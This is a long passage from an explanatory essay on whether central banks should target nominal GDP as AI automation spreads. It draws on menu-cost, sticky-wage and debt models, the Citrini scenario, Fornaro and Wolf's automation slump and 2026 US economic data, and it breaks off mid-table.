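Economists disagree about how much harm cheap credit does, and the more rigorous modern argument for letting prices fall relies on the cost of changing a price. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) turns a short passage in Selgin's book into a mathematical model. A menu cost is a fixed cost of changing a price, however large or small the change. The name comes from restaurants printing new menus, but it also covers the time a shop owner spends deciding what to charge.

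In his Mercatus Center interview, Basil Halperin explained the idea with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. Suppose every firm charges $10 and one doubles its productivity, so its product should now cost half as much as everyone else's. If the central bank keeps nominal wages steady, that firm cuts its price to $5, the other 99 change nothing, and the price index falls by about 0.7 percent. To keep the index stable instead, the central bank has to add money until wages and the other 99 prices have risen by about 0.7 percent. The productive firm then charges $5.03 and the others charge $10.07. Relative prices are correct either way, but stabilizing the index makes the town pay for 100 price changes instead of one. A firm may not bother to change its price by seven cents, but productivity is always rising somewhere, and a central bank that offsets every gain ends up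 moving all the prices.

In the basic model, a representative household supplies all the labour, owns all the firms and buys goods from several sectors of equal size. Labour is the only input. Firms have some market power, but a subsidy cancels its effect, so each firm wants to charge a price equal to the wage divided by its productivity. A firm can change its price at any time, but must hire a fixed amount of extra labour, ψ, to do so. Wages are perfectly flexible and move one for one with the money supply, which the central bank controls.

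When productivity rises in one of the S sectors, the central bank can bring about any of four outcomes:

- Every sector reprices, and the household loses Sψ compared with a world in which changing prices is free.
- The central bank inflates until the productive sector's old price happens to be right. The other sectors reprice, at a cost of (S − 1)ψ.
- The central bank leaves the money supply alone. Only the productive sector reprices, which costs ψ.
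- Nobody reprices, which costs nothing in labour but leaves the productive sector's goods too expensive.

If the productivity gain is large enough to be worth one price change, the best policy is to leave the money supply alone. Money wages then stay constant, and so does nominal GDP, because total spending equals the money supply in this model. Output rises and prices fall in proportion. If the gain is smaller, the central bank should keep all prices where they are.

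Caratelli and Halperin cite researchers who timed workers changing price stickers at five American grocery chains and put these menu costs at 0.7 percent of revenue. The figure was 0.6 percent at a drugstore chain and, on a broader definition, 1.2 percent at an industrial manufacturer. To estimate the total effect, Caratelli and Halperin built a larger model with six sectors, in which individual firms also have good and bad luck and occasionally get to change a price for free. They set menu costs at about 1 percent of revenue, had about a tenth of prices change each month, and matched the shocks to American industrial production from 1984 to 2019. In this model, switching from a strict inflation target to stable money wages was worth a permanent 0.32 percent increase in consumption, or about $190 a year for a household that spends $60,000. This gain is modest but worth having. The estimate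 is for ordinary business cycles and for a wage target, which matches a nominal GDP target exactly only in the basic model.

### Why the standard model prefers stable prices

The Calvo model, the textbook model of sticky prices, supports strict inflation targeting after the same kind of shock. Firms in the model can change prices for free, but only at random times. When one sector becomes more productive, some of its firms cut their prices while the rest are stuck at the old price. Customers then buy too much from the firms that cut prices and too little from the rest.

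The loss from a wrong price grows faster than the error. If it grows with the square of the error, for example, one price that is 10 percent off does 100 units of damage, while two prices that are 5 percent off do 50 units in total. The central bank therefore does best to accept small errors in every sector instead of a large error in one. It loosens policy so that firms in the productive sector want to cut their prices by less and firms elsewhere want to raise theirs slightly.

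The disagreement depends on whether one large price change is worse than many small ones. Caratelli and Halperin know of no attempt to measure this. Halperin thinks the evidence on how firms behave favours menu costs. Prices that the economist Alberto Cavallo collected from online shops show firms ignoring small changes in their costs and responding to large ones, and prices changed more often during the pandemic, when the shocks were big. Neither pattern should appear if chance decided which firms could reprice. But he concedes that the question is still controversial, and the two models often give similar predictions about the economy even when they imply different policies for the central bank.

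Menu costs also justify falling prices only if productivity gains are uneven. If every sector improves by the same proportion, no relative price has to change, and the best policy in Caratelli and Halperin's model is a stable price level, with money wages rising to match productivity. If the improving sector is larger than all the others combined, it is cheaper for the others to reprice, so the average price should go up. The menu-cost argument for falling prices would therefore apply if AI slashed the cost of software and legal work but did little for farming and construction, but not if AI improved almost everything, as the most dramatic forecasts predict.

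Technology might also weaken the argument by making prices cheap to change. Walmart is moving to electronic shelf labels, and Halperin speculated that AI agents might one day do people's shopping. Beckworth doubted that all such frictions would vanish, because people will still think in money terms and prefer debts fixed in money.

### Slow-moving wages

If money wages are hard to change, the case for letting prices fall doesn't depend on productivity gains being uneven. Suppose every worker in the country becomes 6 percent more productive. With stable prices, every employer has to raise pay by 6 percent to keep wages in line with productivity, whereas with stable money wages, firms cut their prices and nobody has to renegotiate a contract. *Optimal Monetary Policy with Staggered Wage and Price Contracts* (2019) sets out the general principle that the central bank should let more of the adjustment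 happen in whichever is more flexible, wages or prices. Strict inflation targeting can be harmful when employers set wages at staggered intervals, because it makes wages do all the adjusting.

Julio Garín, Robert Lester and Eric Sims tested nominal GDP targeting in *On the Desirability of Nominal GDP Targeting* (2016), using a model in which both prices and wages are sticky. They measured each policy's welfare loss relative to an economy where prices and wages adjust freely. Nominal GDP targeting had a significantly smaller loss than inflation targeting, and a smaller loss than a conventional Taylor rule. Its advantage was largest when supply shocks drove the economy and wages were stickier than prices. Output gap targeting did slightly better, but nominal GDP targeting could outperform it when the central bank measured the gap with error.

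Raises are much easier to arrange than pay cuts, a difference that matters for AI but that these models generally ignore. When an oil shock makes a country poorer, real wages have to fall, and letting prices rise lowers them without cutting anyone's nominal pay. When productivity surges, an inflation target requires bigger raises, not pay cuts. So sticky wages are a strong argument for the rule in bad times but a weaker one in a boom.

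Money wages' resistance to falling can even count against the rule. Suppose AI makes an occupation less valuable, so its pay has to fall 6 percent a year relative to the average. On the 4 percent path, the average money wage grows 4 percent, and employers in that occupation have to cut pay by about 2 percent a year or lay people off. With an inflation target and spending growing 8 percent, they could give raises of about 2 percent. Under Selgin's norm, with flat money wages, they would need to cut pay by the full 6 percent. *Downward nominal wage rigidity and the optimal inflation target*, which models this resistance, puts the best inflation rate consistently above 3 percent and as high as 8.8 percent. At the top of that range, the welfare gain is nearly 3.5 percent, about ten times what Caratelli and Halperin found for stable wages. The figures vary a lot with the assumptions, and the two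 studies measure different things, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other. But one result favors higher inflation and the other favors stable wages, and rapid automation would require relative pay cuts in many occupations at once.

### Debts in money terms

Sumner's point that people repay fixed debts out of money income also has a formal version. In *Financial Stability and Nominal GDP Targeting*, Koenig (2024) describes two models, his own from 2013 and Kevin Sheedy's from 2014, in which fixed debts alone are a reason to stabilise nominal GDP.

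Koenig's model has two periods and two kinds of household, one that earns its income in the first period and one that earns it in the second. The late earners borrow from the early earners to eat in the first period. They fix the repayment in dollars before anyone knows how much the economy will produce in the second. Suppose everyone expects it to produce 100 loaves at $1 each, and the borrowers owe $50. The central bank can then hold either the price at $1 or total spending at $100.

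| Loaves produced | Stable price: borrowers get | Stable price: lenders get | Stable spending: borrowers get | Stable spending: lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 120 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

With stable spending, the price rises to $1.25 in the bad year, so the borrowers still earn $100 and their debt is no harder to repay. The same is true in an even worse year, so they can always repay. In the good year the price falls to about 83 cents, and the lenders' $50 buys more. Koenig proved that a credible target for nominal GDP produces the same outcome in this economy as loan contracts that set a repayment for every possible level of output.

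In Sheedy's model, households live indefinitely, differ in patience and produce output with their own labour. With flexible prices, the central bank should stabilise P + wY, where P and Y are the logarithms of the price level and real output, and w is a weight. Nominal GDP targeting, where w equals 1, is best if households have a particular, fairly low aversion to risk, if debts never need refinancing, or if changes in output are permanent. Under more realistic assumptions, w is below 1. If w were one half, output 4 percent above expectations would call for prices only 2 percent lower, so nominal GDP would rise by 2 percent. Sheedy then added Calvo's assumption about prices, which on its own would favour stable inflation. A weighted target remained the best long-run guide, but prices should move towards it gradually.

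In a boom, this argument is mainly about fairness between borrowers and lenders. Under an inflation target, a surge in output raises borrowers' incomes while prices stay stable, so their debts are no harder to repay and they get a windfall. Stable spending lets prices fall, which gives lenders a share of the gain. The rule protects against default in bad years. If everyone expects prices to fall 2 percent a year, the interest rate will already reflect it.

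### What the models have in common

Caratelli and Halperin treat debts, sticky wages, poor information and menu costs as separate reasons for prices to fall when output rises and rise when it falls. Halperin calls nominal GDP targeting "eclectically optimal", meaning that it comes close to the best policy whichever of these frictions matters most. Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, likens this to McCallum's search for a rule that works tolerably well across many models. This is a sensible way to choose policy under uncertainty, but it is less conclusive than it sounds because the models agree on the direction of the price change and differ on its size. Halperin says that nobody has compared the frictions directly and that it isn't clear how anyone would.

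The models also tend to leave out the risk that workers lose their jobs or their share of income. Caratelli and Halperin's household is both worker and owner, so a shift of income from wages to profits could not hurt it. Labour is the only input in their basic model, so the wage bill equals nominal GDP however productive firms become. The borrowers in Koenig's model receive their share of national income without having to find a job. Because the models assume this risk away, their agreement is not evidence that it is absent.

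In practice, a steady 4 percent path for nominal GDP helps workers in a productivity boom only if the gains reach either their pay or the prices they face. For prices to fall along with costs, companies have to compete, and a single dominant AI company could prevent that. elsiejang1 raises that possibility, and also expects housing to stay expensive while software becomes nearly free. She considers the housing exception a minor problem because most of what people in rich countries buy would get cheaper, but it would matter a lot to a family that spends half its income on rent.

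The labour share also has to hold roughly steady. Suppose it drops from 60 percent to 54 percent in a year when spending grows 4 percent and prices fall 2 percent. Total pay then falls by about 6 percent in money and 4.5 percent in purchasing power, even though the central bank has hit its target and output has grown 6 percent. Cheaper goods don't help somebody with no income. As elsiejang1 puts it, "You cannot buy discounted products with money you do not have." A laid-off worker with a mortgage is worse placed than the borrowers in Koenig's model, because his income has fallen while total spending has stayed on its path, and his monthly payment is the same as before.

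## Whether automation raises or lowers total spending

People who lose their jobs buy less, so automation that begins as a supply shock can also become a demand shock. But it can also raise spending, because data centres have to be built and shareholders of AI companies feel richer and spend more. A central bank aiming at 4 percent spending growth might therefore have to either loosen or tighten policy when automation speeds up. In 2026, Wall Street argued about a collapse in spending even though spending was booming in the American data.

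### The channels

Higher productivity lets the economy produce more, but it doesn't make anybody buy the extra output. Its direct effect is on costs, and even there the effect is less certain than it sounds. The economist Simone Lenzu, of New York University and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, breaks down firms' costs in Lenzu (2026), *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*. In that framework, inflation depends on expected inflation and on a cost gap, which measures how far the cost of producing one more unit is from its normal level:

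cost gap = (scale effects + input prices + frictions) − productivity

Scale effects are the cost of stretching production when demand is high. Frictions include expensive credit. Each term is a deviation from normal, so AI lowers inflation only if it raises efficiency by more than it raises the cost of inputs. If competition for chips, electricity and engineers makes a firm's inputs 3 percent more expensive while AI makes the firm 1 percent more efficient, its costs rise 2 percent despite the productivity boom.

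Efficiency can even fall at first, while firms retrain staff, clean up their data and run old and new systems side by side. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Lenzu also warns that most studies of AI's productivity gains measure revenue, so a company that uses AI to charge higher prices looks more efficient than it is. Some evidence suggests that firms use AI mostly in marketing, customer support and other work that brings in revenue, and less in production.

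Automation also moves income from wages to profits. This lowers consumption because workers spend nearly all their income, while rich shareholders save much of theirs. The pessimistic scenarios below depend mainly on this effect.

Fear of automation can cut spending before anyone loses a job. If 100 households that each spend $4,800 a month all save another $240 in case software replaces somebody in the family, their total spending falls 5 percent. American data for October 2026 partly fit this pattern. Personal income rose by $201.8 billion, or 0.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. But Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high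 in October* (2026) notes that the income figure included one-time payments from a Medicare premium rebate. People often save a windfall before they spend it, so one month of higher saving is weak evidence that workers are frightened of AI.

Rising share prices push spending up, though perhaps not by much. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) assumes that the richest tenth of the population spends about 1 cent more for each extra dollar of wealth. At that rate, a $5 trillion rise in the value of shares would add about $50 billion to consumption, less than 0.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

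Investment has had a much larger effect. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was more than 65 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 9 percent for the rest of the S&P 500. Lenzu credits AI-related spending with at least one percentage point of American economic growth. These companies were building for future customers, so demand for labour, chips and concrete rose well before any gain in productivity.

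Lenzu treats this as a "news shock", meaning that good news about the future raises spending today. In the standard equation for demand, if people come to expect next year's output to be 1 percent further above normal, this year's output also rises by 1 percent, unless the real interest rate changes. Prices rise in the meantime if the promised productivity is slow to arrive. The largest AI companies' capital spending has begun to exceed the cash from their operations, and Lenzu cites forecasts that AI infrastructure will need about $1.5 trillion of outside finance over three years. The boom could therefore end quickly if bad news changes lenders' minds.

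### The Citrini essay

In February 2026, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" made famous the idea that automation could cause spending to collapse. James Van Geelen, founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as a fictional memo dated June 2028. Its introduction, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

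In the story, AI agents take over white-collar work within about two years. At first, nominal GDP grows about 7 percent a year and profits soar. But the people who lose their jobs had done much of the country's discretionary spending, and they stop. Losses spread to private lenders and then to the mortgages of people who used to be well paid. By June 2028, unemployment is above 10 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. Brady (2026), in a Fortune newsletter, described the premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Van Geelen and Shah called output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the people who used to earn it "Ghost GDP", as Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) explains.

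The essay helped set off a fall in share prices on 23 February, when IBM lost about 13 percent. Three days later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities had said the essay ignored the basics of macroeconomics.

The basic objection to the idea of Ghost GDP is that every dollar spent on output is a dollar of income for somebody. If wages fall by $100 billion and GDP doesn't fall, then profits, rent or interest must have risen by $100 billion. The people who receive that money can spend it on themselves or invest it in factories and houses, and either way it becomes income for others. If they try to hold on to it instead and nobody borrows it to spend, sales will fall, but GDP will fall too, so the result is still not Ghost GDP.

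Unsold goods are a partial exception, because they count toward GDP as investment in inventories. The economist James Hamilton wrote in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) that rising inventories made the big difference between growth in the second quarter of 2026 and the first estimate for the third. Rising inventories can support GDP for a few quarters, but companies won't keep filling warehouses for two years.

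Total income always equals total spending, but both can fall together in a slump. In the hot dog economy, they were equal at $30 a day and also at $24 a day, when 6 of the 30 people had no work. Automation lowers total spending if the owners' extra spending doesn't make up for what the workers no longer spend, and accounting alone can't show whether it will.

Another reply is that falling prices would help consumers. Software that replaces $100 of labour for $90 would soon cost less, because the price of any given AI ability drops quickly, and competition should pass the savings on. Somebody whose pay falls 10 percent while prices fall 15 percent can afford more than before. Cheap AI would also make it easier to start a business and hire some of the people laid off by other firms. These are good points, but they help least with mortgages, which cause most of the damage in this story, because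 mortgage debts are fixed in money terms.

The best reply to the Citrini story is that governments and central banks can do something about a shortage of spending. Printing money and sending it to households led to inflation during the pandemic, when production was depressed, but in the Citrini story the economy can produce more than ever, so there would be plenty to buy with the new money. The story depends on the authorities standing by while spending collapses, which a central bank with a nominal GDP target would have promised not to do.

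### Fornaro and Wolf's slump

The economist Alex Imas asked in the title of a 2026 Substack post whether advanced AI can lead to negative economic growth. Luca Fornaro of CREI, a research institute in Barcelona, and Martin Wolf of the University of St. Gallen cite the post as a variant of their own idea, which they worked out as a full model.

In the model, production involves many tasks, which lie on a line from 0 to 1. Machines can do the tasks up to a point J, and they are cheap enough that firms always use them for those tasks. Only people can do the rest. Each task receives an equal share of total spending, so J is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, and 1 − J is the labour share. An advance in AI increases J.

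In the model, nine tenths of the population are workers, who have no savings and spend their whole wage every year. The other tenth are capitalists, who own all the machines and don't work. They enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and they save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. Money wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending puts people out of work.

Output (Y) goes to workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption (C) or investment in machines (I):

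Y = (1 − J)Y + C + I

Taking the workers' part away from both sides leaves

JY = C + I

So the owners' income, JY, has to equal what they spend, including what they spend on machines. If the central bank holds the real interest rate at its old level, the value of the machines is the owners' income divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which machines wear out. The owners' consumption and the investment needed to replace old machines both depend on that value. The owners' total spending therefore depends only on JY, and only one value of JY makes their income equal their spending. If J rises, Y has to fall enough to keep JY the same.

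In their numerical example, the owners' share rises from 40 to 43 percent over a few years, and output falls 7 percent, to 0.40/0.43 of its old level. The table applies their formulas to an economy that starts with an output of 100.

| | Before | After, with the real interest rate fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Capitalists' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 |
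| Total output | 100.0 | 93.0 |

Moving $3 of every $100 from workers to capitalists can reduce output by $7. In the simplest case, firms can't change the number of machines. Workers lose $3 and spend $3 less. The real interest rate is 5.5 percent and machines wear out at 15 percent a year, so an extra $3 of yearly profit makes capitalists about $15 richer. They spend 1 cent of each dollar of that added wealth, or 15 cents. Total spending therefore falls by $2.85, and so does total income. Most of that loss falls on workers, who cut spending again, and this repeats until output has fallen by about $7.

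The fall is the same when firms choose their investment. Firms want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but they also expect to sell less, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly. With full employment and enough new machines, output could rise from 100 to 110. Firms don't build those machines when sales are weak, so output settles at 93. Fornaro and Wolf warn that anybody who looks only at unemployment could badly underestimate the loss. Their formulas imply that employment falls about 13 percent, while real hourly wages rise slightly for people who still have jobs.

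Automating makes sense for each firm because it cuts the cost of a task by about 23 percent in this example. But no firm takes account of the spending that is lost when it replaces its workers. Because each task gets an equal share of total spending, revenue falls 7 percent for every firm, including those that automated. The automating firms still sell more units because their prices are lower, but they would have sold fewer if automation had saved them less than 7 percent. Fornaro and Wolf call this the paradox of productivity.

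They say that they do not predict a slump, or even consider it the most likely outcome, and they describe their numbers as highly speculative. The 10 percent gain in potential output is a compromise between the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 1 percent over a decade and much more optimistic ones. They concede in a footnote that AI might speed up scientific discovery and raise trend growth, and that investment and capitalists' consumption might then rise enough to lift total spending.

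The assumption about the interest rate matters even more than the size of the shock. According to their formulas, a long-run real interest rate of about 4.7 percent instead of 5.5 would turn the 7 percent fall into the 10 percent gain. The slump happens because the central bank does not respond for years as output falls. Few central banks would do that on purpose, although one near the lower bound might have no choice. Some other assumptions also probably make the slump larger than it would be in practice, since many American workers have savings or own shares through a pension. Another assumption makes the slump smaller. Everybody in the model foresees what will happen once the shock has arrived, so nobody saves out of fear.

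### What the rule would do about it

A central bank with a nominal GDP target could not hold the real interest rate fixed in this model. The economy starts with no growth and no inflation, so the target path is flat at 100. In the slump, output is 7 percent lower, and prices are about 1.4 percent lower even if money wages don't change, because machines have made production cheaper. Nominal GDP is therefore about 92. High unemployment also lowers money wages, by around 1.4 percent a year in the version of the model that Fornaro and Wolf use to study inflation, so spending falls further below the path each year. The central bank would have to lower rates until spending returned to 100.

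A level target should also help earlier, as it did for the firm with the half-built factory, because firms in the model invest less in machines when they expect weak sales. An inflation target would give a less reliable signal because, as Fornaro and Wolf find, automation can raise prices at first if the central bank tries to maintain full employment.

Restoring spending wouldn't necessarily restore every job, because workers would receive 57 percent of the total instead of 60. The rule would be slower to help in the Citrini story, where nominal GDP at first grows 7 percent a year. A central bank targeting a 4 percent path would tighten while white-collar workers were losing their jobs, and would loosen only once spending fell.

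### The boom of 2026

American spending was not weak in 2026. The table gives annualized percentage growth for the four most recent quarters. Private domestic demand is consumer spending plus private fixed investment, adjusted for inflation. It leaves out inventories, trade and government, so some economists prefer it as a measure of underlying demand. The price index is the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2 percent inflation target.

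| Quarter | Nominal GDP | Real GDP | PCE prices | Private domestic demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The latest row comes from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. The table uses BEA's final estimate for the end of 2025, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, and the August estimate in BEA (2026) for the second quarter. At the end of September, BEA raised its estimates of real growth to 2.5 percent for the first quarter and 2.2 percent for the second, so spending probably grew a little faster than the table implies.

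Nominal GDP grew about 6 percent over the four quarters. The increase in spending went mostly into prices in the second quarter and mostly into output in the third. Somebody watching only quarterly inflation would have seen an emergency in the spring and near success in the summer, but spending was growing too fast for a 4 percent path in both quarters. Inflation over the whole year was still high. PCE prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and core prices, which exclude food and energy, were 3.3 percent higher, the fastest rise in three years.

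AI investment was one cause. Brown attributes the third quarter's upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI buildout and software had pushed up. But much of the money went abroad. If a company builds a $1 billion data centre with $600 million of imported equipment, GDP rises by only $400 million because imports are subtracted. Econbrowser's October post called AI investment "gangbuster" but judged its net contribution to growth more modest for this reason. Imports also mean that nominal GDP can understate the strength of American demand. Private domestic demand grew 5.8 percent in the third quarter, while real GDP grew 4.3 percent.

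Tariffs and energy prices also raised inflation, and officials disagreed about whether those effects would fade. Xinhua quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, as saying "America's inflation problem is bigger than an energy shock." The spending figures support her, because tariffs and oil shocks are supply shocks, which by themselves should leave nominal GDP roughly where it was. They don't explain spending growth 2 points above a 4 percent path, which monetary policy could have held down.

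### What the rule implies now

Ireland's interest rate formula, with a neutral rate of 3 percent and a 4 percent path for spending growth, gives a rate of 6 percent when spending grows 6 percent. The Federal Reserve's target range in early December 2026 was 3.75 to 4 percent.

Changing the assumptions narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With a 5 percent path, which some supporters of the rule have suggested, the formula gives about 4.6 percent. Only a path of about 5.5 percent would justify the current rate, and that would imply inflation well above 2 percent unless trend growth had risen a lot. The neutral rate might also have changed, probably upward, which would strengthen the case for tightening. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the interest rate that maintains full employment rises at first because firms need to invest heavily to automate. If AI investment had raised the neutral rate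 to 4 percent, the formula would give 7 percent.

Under a level target, the central bank would also have an overshoot to correct. If the path had started at 100 in the third quarter of 2025, spending a year later would be 106, against a target of 104. Returning to the path within one year would limit spending growth to 2 percent, which would almost certainly mean a recession if prices were still rising 3 percent. Returning over three years would allow growth of 3.3 percent a year, which is tight but less dangerous. A path that started before the pandemic would show a much larger overshoot, since spending had already passed Ireland's path by the end of 2021.

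Sumner and Beckworth would look at forecasts instead of past growth, which makes the case for tightening a little weaker. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports estimates from late November that real growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter. If prices rise 2 to 3 percent, spending would still grow 5 or 6 percent, which is too fast for the target path. Only a much sharper slowdown would change the conclusion.

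An ordinary inflation target also implies raising interest rates. Markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter point on 9 December and again in January, and Governor Christopher Waller had said he could support a half-point rise. The inflation target and the nominal GDP level target would imply different policies if AI's productivity gains pulled inflation below 2 percent while spending was still growing 6 percent.

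Higher rates might not slow the AI boom much. According to the Econbrowser post, they would probably hurt housebuilding most, which was already weak. A technology company that expects enormous returns from a data centre cares less about an extra percentage point of interest than a couple taking out a mortgage does. Technology companies may become more sensitive to rates as they borrow more.

The boom of 2026 is also not evidence against the slump, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model a slump can follow a boom. When the central bank maintains full employment, investment leads the expansion and the interest rate needed for full employment rises. Once firms have built the machines, investment slows, workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption, and the rate has to fall below where it started. To keep spending on a steady path, the central bank would tighten in the early years and loosen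 later.

The harder case is if funding for AI dries up before AI raises productivity. Lenzu worries about high costs combined with fragile financial markets, a kind of stagflation that a single interest rate is badly suited to fix. A nominal GDP target would at least settle which way to move the rate. If lenders pulled out and spending fell below its target path, the central bank would cut the rate, even with inflation still above 2 percent.

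## How jobs can be lost while spending stays on target

A firm's wage bill is the average wage times the number of people it employs. Across the whole economy, the same product equals the part of nominal GDP that goes to workers:

wage × employment = labour share × nominal GDP

"Wage" here means everything an employer pays for a worker in a year, including benefits. The equation is an identity, so it holds by definition, whatever the central bank does and however good the machines are. In growth rates it becomes, approximately:

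employment growth = nominal GDP growth + change in the labour share − wage growth

A central bank can keep nominal GDP on its path, but it doesn't control the labour share or wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, the labour share falls. Wages then have to grow more slowly, or people lose their jobs.

If total spending grows 4 percent a year, the number of jobs depends on the labour share and money wages, whether AI raises real output by 1 percent or by 10. Higher productivity lets each wage buy more, but it adds jobs only if it changes the labour share or money wages.

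### How fast the labour share can fall

Suppose an economy has $100 of nominal GDP, of which workers get $60. Spending grows 4 percent a year and the labour force grows 0.5 percent. These numbers and the arithmetic that follows are illustrative, not a forecast from any study.

If the labour share stays at 60 percent, total pay rises to $62.40 in the first year, and the average wage can rise 3.5 percent with everybody at work. If the labour share instead falls to 57 percent over three years, while nominal GDP grows to $112.49, total pay ends at $64.12, 6.9 percent more than at the start. The labour force is 1.5 percent larger by then, so the average wage can rise about 1.7 percent a year without anybody losing a job. Those raises would be half as big as with a steady labour share and slightly below 2 percent inflation.

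If the same drop happens in a single year, workers get 57 percent of $104, or $59.28. Total pay has fallen 1.2 percent while the number of people who want work has grown, so full employment requires a wage cut of 1.7 percent. If employers leave wages where they are, an extra 1.7 percent of the labour force has no job, even though spending has grown as the central bank promised.

Either money wages fall or jobs disappear if the labour share falls faster than a threshold, which is roughly the growth of spending minus the growth of the labour force. In this example the threshold is 3.5 percent a year, so a fall in the labour share from 60 percent to below 58 within a year would exceed it. Spending growth of 5 percent would raise the threshold to 4.5 percent. Under the version of Selgin's norm in which spending grows only as fast as the labour force, the threshold is zero.

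A fall of 3.5 percent in one year would be very fast. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation of an AI slump, the labour share closes half of its remaining gap to 57 percent each year. It falls from 60 to 58.5 percent in the first year, a 2.5 percent drop, and then falls more slowly.

The threshold assumes that employers stop giving raises altogether when the labour share falls, so it may overstate how much room the rule has. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American hourly wages rose 3 percent over the previous year. If employers keep giving 3 percent raises, these use up most of the growth in spending, and a fall in the labour share of only half a percent a year is enough to reduce employment. The table shows the first year in each case.

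| Labour share after one year | Wage growth that keeps everybody employed, percent | Labour force without jobs if wages stay flat, percent | Labour force without jobs if wages grow 3 percent, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 (on the way to 57 after three years) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 58.5 (Fornaro and Wolf's first year) | 0.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 57 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The size of raises also determines how long the job losses last. Suppose the labour share falls to 57 percent in one year and then stays there. Total pay then grows 4 percent a year again. If wages stay frozen, the missing 1.7 percent of jobs return in about six months. If employers keep giving 3 percent raises, only about half a percentage point a year is left for reducing unemployment, and the missing 4.6 percent of jobs take about nine years to return. A steady spending path can therefore absorb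 a sudden shift towards machines fairly well, but only if wage growth slows a lot while unemployment is high.

### Whether wages adjust

Wage growth usually slows when jobs are scarce, but actual wage cuts are less common. Fornaro and Wolf cite a study by Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska, *Downward rigidity in the wage for new hires* (2025), which tracked the wages that employers posted in job advertisements. Posted wages for a given job rarely fell. They rose strongly when unemployment fell but did not respond when it rose. A firm that is reluctant to cut the pay of its existing staff could still create jobs by offering new hires less, but the evidence suggests that firms seldom do.

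Fornaro and Wolf assume in their model that money wages rise about 5 percent a year when employment is 10 percent above its normal level, but fall only about 1 percent a year when it is 10 percent below.

On the flat nominal GDP path in their economy, the threshold would be zero. Once the labour share has settled at 57 percent, employing everybody at the old wage would cost $60 of every $100 spent, but only $57 would be available. The central bank would be on target, but about 5 percent of jobs would be missing until money wages had fallen by the same 5 percent. If wages adjusted at the speed their model assumes, the shortfall would take about seven years to halve. On a path that rises 4 percent a year, employers could make the same adjustment by giving smaller raises for a few years. This is a good reason to prefer a growing path to one that keeps money wages flat, such as Selgin's.

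### One interest rate for two sectors

The identity describes averages, and AI is unlikely to affect every industry equally. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), models an economy with two sectors. One sector, with 30 percent of spending and 30 percent of workers, adopts AI, while the other does not change. Households divide their spending between them in fixed proportions, and workers can't move from one to the other. Prices adjust only partly in the year AI arrives, and money wages cannot fall below their previous level.

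They compare two kinds of AI. Augmentation makes workers more productive at the tasks they keep, raising labour productivity by 3 percent in their example. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, raising the machines' share of tasks from 30 to 34 percent in the example. They chose these sizes so that both would raise the AI sector's output by the same amount if everyone stayed employed.

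Both kinds eliminate jobs. With augmentation, each worker produces more, but firms pass only part of their savings on to customers, so sales don't rise enough to keep everyone employed. If prices were fully flexible, augmentation would eliminate no jobs.

When firms automate, machines take over work that people used to do, and every firm wants more machines at once. The supply of machines in the sector is fixed for the year, so their rental price rises by about 15 percent, according to the model's equations. That raises costs and prices, and customers buy less. The paper calls this the capital-substitution externality, because no firm considers that its own demand makes machines more expensive for the others. Flexible prices make this worse, since firms then pass on the higher costs in full.

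The central bank in the model sets an interest rate, which determines total spending:

1 + i = (1/β) × (X̄/X)

Here i is the interest rate, X is total spending this year, X̄ is total spending before AI arrived, and β, which is 0.96, measures how much households value spending next year compared with spending now. The model has no investment, trade or government, so X is nominal GDP. If the central bank keeps X equal to X̄, the last fraction equals 1 and the interest rate stays at about 4.2 percent. A central bank with a nominal GDP target would therefore not change the rate, and the unemployment would remain.

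This is close to a direct test of the rule. The equation also assumes that households expect next year's spending to be at its old level, which is what a central bank would promise under a level target with a flat path. The rate cuts in the table come from Brault and colleagues, and the other figures follow from their equations.

| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
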